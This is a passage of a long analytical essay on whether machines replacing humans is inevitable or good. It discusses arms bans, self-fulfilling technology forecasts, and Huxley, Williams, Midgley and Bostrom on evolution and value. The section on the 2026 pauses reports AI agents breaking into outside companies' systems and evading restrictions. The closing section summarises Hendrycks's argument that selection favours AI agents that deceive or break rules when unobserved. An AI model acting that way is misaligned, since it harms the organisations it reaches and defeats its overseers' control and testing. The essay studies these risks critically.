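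Coordination gets harder as more groups take part. The philosopher Max More relied on this in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), another reply to Joy, in which he asked how anyone could restrain every company, government and hidden group in the world. If a hundred groups could build something, and each had a 99 per cent chance of obeying a ban, the chance that all of them would obey would be 37 per cent. But a ban that a few groups break may still make a technology rarer and slower to arrive. More also warned that coercive enforcement would turn Joy's fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". He may have been right, but this is an argument against enforcing a ban, and it assumes that enforcement is possible.

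### How evolution made choices look like laws

Moravec told Platt that progress "really is evolution", because it involves the selection and growth of information that passes from one generation to the next. Even if that is so, the outcome depends on who or what does the selecting. Customers would select household robots, within whatever laws governed their sale. Moravec had written in 1993 that the choices of human communities would shape the evolution of robots, since only companies that pleased their customers would survive. By his own account, then, the people he compared to mosquitoes would also help drive this evolution.

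Vinge called the Singularity an inevitable consequence of humans' "natural competitiveness". This makes rivalry sound like a fixed trait of the species, but how people compete depends a great deal on the rules they live under. Companies, for example, compete fiercely but generally don't destroy each other's factories. A Books & Culture review of a book on technological change notes that accounts of technology as following a natural path often draw on biological analogies. Such analogies make it easy to forget that trends have causes, including people's decisions.

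In a passage of *Robot* (1999) that Joy quoted, Moravec wrote that after a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials in only a few thousand years. In a completely free market, he argued, superior robots would do the same to humans by bidding up the price of land and energy until people could not afford to live. But he added that people do not live in a completely free market, and that governments could use taxes to support humans "in high style", perhaps for a long while. The comparison with marsupials leaves out government intervention, which is the part of his argument that matters most for steering.

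The comparison also simplifies the biology, since even under natural selection the supposedly superior northern animals did not simply replace the southern ones. Opossums, which are marsupials, spread north from South America and now live as far away as Canada. Armadillos and porcupines, which are not marsupials, also spread north. South America's large predators related to marsupials seem to have died out before most of the northern carnivores arrived.

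### What happened when people tried to stop

The United States unconditionally gave up biological weapons in 1969, which Joy called a shining example of relinquishment. American officials had realised that such weapons took enormous effort to create but rogue states or terrorists could then easily copy them, so the country would be safer if it stopped developing them. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, and more than 180 countries have joined it.

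Joy did not mention that the Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The convention did not provide for inspections, so the other members had no reliable way to detect it. Vinge could fairly have cited this as an example of a ban that left a dangerous technology to someone else.

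But the United States did not restart its own programme, and most governments have never built biological weapons. The example counts against the idea that technological development follows a law of nature, and it shows that rivalry does not always lead governments to build a weapon, even in the Cold War. Restraint was easier because the United States already had nuclear weapons and gained little from biological ones. It was also easier because the convention bans weapons but allows research on the same germs for medicine and defence. This approach is closer to what Kurzweil wanted than to Joy's limits on knowledge.

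In 1974, when biologists had just learned to join DNA from different species, the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. As far as anyone knows, they all did. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments now required more secure laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

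Asilomar shows that researchers can coordinate a short delay and use the time to change how they work. It did not stop genetic engineering, and its organisers did not intend it to. The researchers there had advantages that AI developers lack. Their field was small, most of them relied on public grants, and nobody was yet selling a product.

Consumer demand played no part in either case. Chlorofluorocarbons are a better test, because millions of people were buying refrigerators and spray cans that contained them when scientists found that these gases were destroying the ozone layer. Governments have since phased out almost all production of them under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. People still wanted refrigerators and spray cans, and manufacturers found other ways to make them. The phase-out worked because there were good substitutes, which are less likely to exist when people want the dangerous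 ability itself.

### Forecasts that engineers work to fulfil

Computing seems a better candidate for a law of nature, since its progress has been so regular. But the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that a steady technological trend persists partly because engineers and their managers expect it to.

MacKenzie's main example was the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry roughly agreed on how quickly speeds would rise, for instance by a factor of ten every five years. Designers used such estimates to judge how fast their next machine had to be to compete. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer told MacKenzie he had decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told the designer to expect chips about four times as fast, so he added enough processors to make up the remaining factor of 2.5.

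The forecast also held designers back. A machine fifty times as fast would have cost more and been more likely to fail, and few customers would pay over $20 million. Engineers therefore aimed for the expected speed rather than the highest possible one. Because they aimed for it, they often reached it, which made the next forecast more convincing.

MacKenzie also applied the idea to things people did not want. Managers who disliked the cost and disruption of mechanising a factory often went ahead because they assumed their competitors would.

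He did not claim that every forecast is self-fulfilling. Many fail, and materials limit what engineers can do. He remarked that hardly anyone had studied what caused Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", according to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. From the 1990s, chip companies published joint roadmaps so that each supplier knew what the others would need and when.

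Mollick (2006) found that academics and journalists treated Moore's law as the leading example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he thought this reputation did not fit the law's record well. In 1975, Moore himself revised his 1965 forecast of a doubling every year to one every two years. Walden Rhines, a former head of the chip-design company Mentor Graphics, prefers to explain the trend with a learning curve, in which the cost of a transistor falls by a steady percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* takes a middle position, in which materials limit how fast engineers can shrink circuits, while consumer demand and public forecasts affect the pace.

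On any of these accounts, the trend depends on what people decide. A learning curve, for example, advances only while customers keep buying chips. Moore's law has been very regular even though it depends on such decisions, so regularity alone cannot establish that trying to steer a trend is futile.

### Did the claim discourage anyone?

Joy recalled that reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s gave him "a sense of calm", because it suggested that incredible progress was possible and perhaps inevitable. If that was the future, he did not feel pressed to solve so many problems in the present. When he reread the book more than ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

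Joy's friend Danny Hillis, the computer scientist who wanted to evolve software for aeroplanes, still seemed calm in the late 1990s. When Joy flew to Los Angeles to ask him about Kurzweil's forecast that humans would merge with robots, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

But Kurzweil and Moravec also treated their futures as more or less certain, and reading them turned Joy into a campaigner. Such claims had calmed him when he expected a good outcome, but they alarmed him when he did not. Cases like his challenge the view that calling a future inevitable makes people passive.

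MacKenzie reported a clearer case of discouragement among people who thought it dangerous to make nuclear missiles more accurate. An accurate missile can destroy an enemy's missiles before launch, which may tempt a government to strike first. These opponents often felt unable to resist greater accuracy because they assumed that it was inevitable and that no arms control agreement could stop it. MacKenzie argued that their failure to oppose it helped make it possible.

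*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of United States Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found similar reasoning about AI. Industry witnesses often presented its development as unavoidable. William Dally of Nvidia told senators that the genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", which the analysis attributes to a belief in technological inevitability.

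He may simply have been making a reasonable forecast about politics. Although his belief that AI would arrive led him to rule out a pause, he still tried to steer its development through regulation. In September 2023 he and a Republican colleague, Josh Hawley, proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced AI models.

The claim that the futurists of the 1990s discouraged steering is therefore an inference from texts and recollections, which record what some people said and how a few of them felt. These sources do not show how many readers gave up on something they would otherwise have tried, or whether a less fatalistic *Mind Children* would have led to different laws.

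### Experiments on what seems certain

Psychologists have tested a narrower idea, that people come to favour whatever they think will happen. In a study published in 2002, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and people without a party shortly before the 2000 American presidential election. Different versions of the survey made either George W. Bush or Al Gore seem more likely to win. Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate's presidency as more desirable when they thought he was more likely to win, even if they opposed him. People without a party showed no such shift.

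In a second study, 203 students considered a rise or fall in their tuition fees. The researchers varied the size of the change and how likely it seemed. Students judged a change more desirable when it seemed more likely, but only if it was large enough to matter to them. People apparently adjusted their wishes to fit their expectations mainly when they had something at stake.

A small doubt can reverse the effect. In 2012 Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told some people that lower speed limits would definitely come into force, and others that they probably would. Compared with people who had heard nothing about the government's plans, the first group liked the limits more and the second group liked them less. If this applies to technology, people might accept machine succession when told it is certain but resist it when told it is very likely.

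In a 2018 study, Laurin compared people's responses in the days just before and just after San Francisco restricted the sale of bottled water, Ontario extended its smoking ban, and Donald Trump became president. In each case people rationalised the change more once it had taken effect, although they had already known it was coming. An event seems to change minds less while it is still in the future, and Moravec's human-class robots were more than forty years away when he wrote about them.

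None of these experiments concerned intelligent machines, and they measured what people thought, not whether they stopped trying to change things. A person can come to see some good in a tuition increase and still sign a petition against it. The experiments make it plausible that talk of inevitability weakened opposition to machine succession, but they cannot show that it did.

### The pauses of 2026

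In the summer of 2026, two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, slowed parts of their work without waiting for their rivals. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

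OpenAI went further in late September, after more of its agents had evaded restrictions. It announced a pause in all other training and testing of its most capable models, and in running them with tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

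These decisions contradict the claim that no competitor can ever risk stopping. In terms of the earlier example, the incidents had reduced the payoff from building, much as a fine would. The decisions are weaker evidence about how long a company can stay paused. OpenAI's pause in August lasted two weeks, and it began releasing a new flagship model on 3 September. Anthropic launched a new model on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's second pause.

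Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a more lasting slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which a company can admit without falling far behind its competitors, whereas an agreement on pace requires other companies to join. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although he noted that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

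A government could change a rival's calculation by imposing penalties, but in late September President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Days later he and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. His refusal makes a long pause less likely. But unlike a law of evolution, it is a policy he chose, and he or a later president could reverse it.

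## Does coming next mean being better? Huxley, Williams and Bostrom

Even if machine succession were certain, people could still ask whether to welcome it. Astronomers expect the Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, but nobody concludes that this would be good.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the general problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morality would start with what is the case and then, without explanation, begin to say what people ought to do. Hume wanted them to justify this change, because he could not see how facts alone could imply what ought to be.

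The last step of the succession argument goes from "evolution will replace humans with machines" to "it is good that machines will replace humans". Adding that evolution is progress does not by itself justify this step. If "progress" means only that machines will be more complex or more intelligent, a defender still has to show that greater complexity or intelligence is better. If it means that whatever comes later is better, the defender has assumed the conclusion.

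Kurzweil mixed the two meanings in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he wrote that evolution moves toward greater complexity, intelligence, beauty and love. Researchers can at least try to measure complexity in fossils, but they have not found a trend toward love there. Minsky's reasoning has a similar gap. He did not want to waste the work of earlier creatures, but their struggles do not by themselves oblige anyone to build a successor.

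Some philosophers think certain facts imply obligations. John Searle argued in 1964 that someone who has promised to pay five dollars ought, for that reason, to pay it. Even if he was right, the obligation comes from the practice of promising, and the history of life contains nothing like a promise.

### Huxley's lichens

In his 1893 Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley accepted that people's moral feelings had probably evolved. But he argued that their immoral feelings had evolved too, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". He thought evolution might explain where both kinds of feeling came from, but gave no reason to act on one rather than the other.

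Huxley blamed part of the confusion on the phrase "survival of the fittest". "Fittest" sounds like "best", but which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere grew much colder, he wrote, the fittest plants there might be lichens and microscopic algae.

Huxley thought that moral progress in human society means opposing the struggle for existence at every step. Morality requires people to restrain themselves and help each other, even though competition favours those who push others aside. The aim of morality is "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". A public hospital, for example, serves this aim by treating people who would otherwise die.

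Huxley argued in 1894 that humans can oppose evolution even though they are products of it. He compared society to a garden. The gardener is as natural as the weeds, but the garden will last only as long as someone keeps weeding it. The critic Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, feared that people would lose the fight against evolution. Huxley was more hopeful, because people had already turned relatives of the wolf into sheepdogs, but he expected the struggle to last as long as the world.

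Huxley went further than his argument justified. If evolution is no guide to what is right, neither is the opposite of what it favours. A parent who feeds a hungry child does what selection favours, and is right to do it. The safer conclusion is that people have to judge each product of evolution on its merits, which is enough to reject the inference that whatever comes next is better.

### Williams's case against natural selection

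The American evolutionary biologist George C. Williams thought Huxley was too mild in describing nature as morally indifferent. Williams (1988), in *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, called natural selection "a process for maximizing short-sighted selfishness" and condemned it as grossly immoral. He judged selection as pacifists judge war, by the harm it regularly does, whether or not anyone intends it. Lightning and rattlesnakes can both kill, but only rattlesnakes have weapons that evolved to do so.

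Animals do help each other, but Williams thought biologists could explain this without any general kindness. Some animals expect a return, and others respond to manipulation. Most often, they are helping relatives. William Hamilton had shown in 1964 that selection favours such help when:

rB > C

Here C is the cost to the helper and B is the benefit to the relative, both measured in offspring, and r is the share of genes they have in common by descent. Suppose that an alarm call leaves a ground squirrel with one fewer future offspring on average and its relative with three more. Selection favours calling if the relative is a full sister, because r is 0.5 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, but not if she is a niece, because r is 0.25 and the result is only 0.75. Ground squirrels do call more when close relatives are nearby.

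Williams's other examples were much less pleasant. When a male langur monkey takes over a group of females, he may try to kill their unweaned infants, because a mother who stops nursing becomes fertile sooner. An infant's female relatives often fight him together, but if he kills it, the mother soon mates with him. One researcher watched a black eagle chick attack its smaller nest mate hundreds of times over three days, until the smaller chick died. In one colony of ground squirrels, other ground squirrels killed about 8 per cent of the young.

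Williams also compared killing among animals with murder among people. He calculated that an observer would have to watch ten residents of Houston, then apparently the most murderous large American city, for three centuries to have a good chance of seeing one murder. People who watch a wild animal population for a thousand hours usually record a killing. The comparison is rough, because they can see many animals at once. But even with a hundred animals in view, a thousand hours adds up to only about 11 years of animal life, against 3,000 years of human life for the ten residents.

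In *Befriending an Amoral Nature*, the theologian John Cobb (1988) replied that it is inappropriate to judge nature morally. He saw nothing evil in people's concern for their relatives, and wanted them to extend it to the whole human race. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy (1988), whose research on langurs Williams had used, doubted in *Comments on George Williams's Essay on Morality and Nature* that people could fully escape their evolved selfishness. In his *Reply to Comments*, Williams agreed that people must keep working to widen their sympathies, but he still rejected the idea that evolution is consistently good.

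Cobb was probably right that a process without a mind, such as natural selection, cannot do wrong. But this does not help the futurists, because the mere fact that such a process made something is no reason to praise it.

Cultural evolution has the same problem as genetic evolution. Williams pointed out that a meme spreads because it is good at spreading, whether or not it makes people healthier or happier. He wrote that cigarette smoking had spread through many populations faster than sound public health practices. He thought the selection of memes was perhaps "a bit less deplorable" than that of genes, because people can sometimes foresee the consequences of adopting a meme. That foresight is a reason to choose carefully among possible futures, including those with intelligent machines.

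### Midgley's escalator

The British philosopher Mary Midgley criticised the habit of treating evolution as a promise of progress in her book *Evolution as a Religion* (1985). According to Books & Culture, she named this habit the "escalator fallacy" there. Her shorter article of the same title (Midgley, 1987) described an imagined escalator that rises from lifeless matter through plants and animals to humans, and then to something higher. She argued that Darwin's theory implies a branching bush and gives no reason to single out intelligence as the point of the whole process.

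One of her examples was the molecular biologist William Day, who predicted in 1979 that a superior species called "Omega man" would succeed humans, perhaps in fewer than 10,000 years. Natural selection was too slow to produce it by then, so Day concluded that "Man will make him". Moravec and Kurzweil later reasoned in much the same way, but their successors to humanity were machines rather than improved humans.

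Midgley asked what the designers of such a being would aim for. They might want a super-Einstein, a super-Beethoven or a super-Buddha, and intelligence tests could not help them choose. Cleverness is useful, but it is an added danger when people misuse it.

She also objected to "a duty to produce the inevitable". Nobody needs to be told to work for something that will happen anyway, and if it will happen only when people work for it, they need a reason to want it. She thought writers of this kind often presented a future as obligatory because it was coming and as inevitable because it was good, which left both claims without independent support.

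*Evolution as a Religion: Mary Midgley's Hopes and Fears* (2020) criticises Midgley's attempt to clear Darwin himself of such ideas. She seems to have been too generous to him, since he sometimes wrote of evolution as progress. But this criticism concerns Darwin's reputation more than the escalator. Even if he had fully believed in the escalator, he would still have needed evidence for it and a reason to call its final stage better.

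### A defence without evolution

The futurists could drop the evolutionary premise. Machines might know more than people, last much longer and continue human culture in places where human bodies could not survive. Someone who values knowledge has a reason to want more of it, whether or not evolution has a direction. Midgley accepted that people could argue that building superior beings was desirable, but the project would then have to compete on its merits with others, such as ending famine.

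This is the futurists' best defence. But a machine could store every book ever written without understanding or feeling anything. A long life would then be no better for the machine than it is for a stone. So the futurists have to show that the machines would be conscious, or that knowledge and culture are worth having even when nobody is there to enjoy them.

The defender also has to explain why the machines should replace people. If the machines would have excellent lives, that may be a reason to create them, but not a reason for humans to disappear. Moravec's image of robots as children doesn't settle this, because parents can be glad that their children will outlive them and still object to being forced out of their home.

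Finally, the machines would have to stay worth creating. People might build machines that love music and mathematics, but if those machines compete and redesign themselves, their descendants may love neither.

### Bostrom's two futures

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) examined what competition might do to such minds. He criticised the view that people can trust evolution to keep moving in a good direction because it has produced consciousness, language and reason. He called this view Panglossian, after the optimistic tutor in Voltaire's *Candide*. Bostrom described two possible futures in which life becomes ever more complex and capable while losing most of what makes it valuable.

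In the first, people can upload their minds by scanning a brain in enough detail for a computer to run a copy of it. Uploads then find that they can save money by hiring specialised modules. One might hire an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module, and finally an executive module to make its personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves are less efficient, and they gradually lose out to those that hire modules.

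Eventually there may be no human-like minds left, only modules and vast networks of modules, none of them conscious. This society could be richer and cleverer than any today, but there would be nobody in it to benefit. For Bostrom, the disaster would be the absence of conscious minds, not the replacement of biological humans by machines as such, since he thought it made no fundamental moral difference whether a mind ran on neurons or silicon.

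In the second future, the workers are still conscious but no longer do anything for its own sake. Humour, friendship, games and art helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, or at least did not stop them from doing so. In a different economy, the most successful workers might be those who spend all their time on dull, repetitive tasks, improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

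People avoid this today partly because they reproduce slowly and most do not want as many children as possible. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. Suppose the economy doubled every year, far faster than it does now, while the number of uploads doubled every month. After a year, 4,096 times as many uploads would share an economy only twice as large, and average income would have fallen to about one two-thousandth of its starting level. To keep running, an upload would have to spend nearly all its time on paid work.

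### Would competition remove what people value?

Both futures depend on competition in which even small inefficiencies put a group at a disadvantage. Suppose two groups of uploads start with equal wealth. The first reinvests everything and grows 10 per cent richer each year. The second spends a little on music and conversation and grows 9 per cent richer.

| Time | Music lovers' share of all wealth |
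|---|---|
| Start | 50% |
| After 100 years | 29% |
| After 500 years | 1% |
| After 1,000 years | 0.01% |

The music lovers grow richer every year, although their share almost vanishes. Bostrom distinguished this loss of share from dying out, but he considered both disasters, because the other group would use up resources that could have supported better lives. Growth also cannot continue for ever, and once every resource has an owner, the music lovers will survive only if the much more powerful group respects their property.

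Bostrom was not certain that the music lovers would lose a fight over it. Unlike two species of barnacle competing for the same rock, intelligent agents can negotiate and form alliances. Some of the music lovers might join the winning side early in return for permanent protection.

Some traits survive because they are a burden. Only a healthy peacock can bear a large tail, so peahens can treat the tail as a sign of health that a weaker bird could not easily fake. Jokes and music may advertise human abilities in the same way, but Bostrom doubted that this would protect them in future. Many displays evolved to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce without mates. An auditor might also be able to inspect a mind directly, just as a bank now checks a borrower's accounts and ignores his expensive watch. Some displays are also pure waste, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest competed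 by destroying their own wealth in public.

The weakest assumption is that consciousness and enjoyment would be a competitive disadvantage. Nobody knows what consciousness is for. If any system capable of flexible thought is conscious, competition cannot remove consciousness without also removing flexible thought. Bostrom acknowledged that modules might have to fit each other so closely that the most efficient arrangement would be about as complex as a human mind.

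Enjoyment can also lead to useful work. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries largely because they found them beautiful, and their results now help to protect online payments. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), Bostrom warned readers not to judge an upload's life by how they would feel if they had to work constantly. Selection might favour workers who love drudgery. Such a world would contain less suffering than his second future suggests, but it would still lack most of the things people now live for.

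These doubts make the two futures less likely but don't rule them out. Bostrom showed that evolution might lead to a terrible outcome even while intelligence kept increasing, which was all he needed to show.

### Control of evolution

Bostrom argued that if evolution leads to one of these futures by default, people can avoid it only by changing which traits evolution selects for. Preventing every harmful variant from arising would probably require a society that never changed. A government could instead tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that still enjoy things. In the example above, a tax that cut the first group's growth to 9 per cent would hold the music lovers' share at half.

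But a country with such a tax would grow more slowly than one without it, so the same competition would reappear between countries. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton" could control evolution in the long run. He defined this as a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level.

This conclusion is less dramatic than it sounds, because Bostrom's examples of a singleton included a stable alliance of leading powers and even a widely shared, self-enforcing moral code. He was saying, more or less, that a worldwide coordination problem needs worldwide coordination. The history of treaties and bans leaves it open whether people could achieve that. Partial agreements might also delay the outcome for a long time. Even with no tax, the music lovers in the example still have more than a quarter of the wealth after a century. Bostrom accepted that under a singleton, an oppressive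 regime could become global and permanent.

### Hendrycks's warning

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks gave a similar warning about the AI systems that companies and armies are likely to build. He argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Selection can act on AI systems because they differ from each other, new ones keep features of old ones, and some spread more widely than others.

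In one of his examples, a company tells its AI agent not to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy it. Suppose agents with the weaker rule earn 5 per cent more and companies copy agents in proportion to their earnings. If one agent in a hundred starts with the weaker rule, these agents will be the majority after about 95 rounds of copying. That would take more than 2,000 years at the pace of human generations, but only eight years with a new version every month. Fines larger than the gains from cheating would reverse the trend.

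Moravec had used the idea that evolution continues in machines to make succession seem natural and acceptable. Hendrycks used it to argue that people should intervene by carefully designing AI agents' motives, limiting what the agents can do and creating institutions that reward cooperation. They disagreed much more about what would be good than about whether machines could evolve.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, applies his word "selfish" to any trait that expands the influence of AI at the expense of humans. An AI that helped people to build cleverer but less understandable systems would count, whatever its aims. Selection could well favour such traits. But Hendrycks also wrote that the most influential agents would have "no motivation to cooperate with humans". That claim about motives needs separate evidence, because even wheat,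 which has no motives, has spread over much of the world and made billions of people depend on it.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich raised another objection in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. They compared the development of AI to the domestication of animals. People bred dogs to be tame, and customers may likewise choose AI systems that are obedient and harmless, so even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish ones. But they agreed with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they went "feral" and began to reproduce and compete without human supervision.

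Domestication works best on traits that people can see. A breeder soon learns which puppies bite, but an AI agent that breaks rules only when nobody is checking may pass every test and sell well. Hendrycks expected selection to favour deception for a similar reason.

But present AI systems do not reproduce, as Rainey noted, so developers can still change the next version directly instead of waiting for a better-behaved rival to outcompete it. Hendrycks's forecast is less secure while developers keep that control, which they may lose if AI systems begin to copy and modify themselves.
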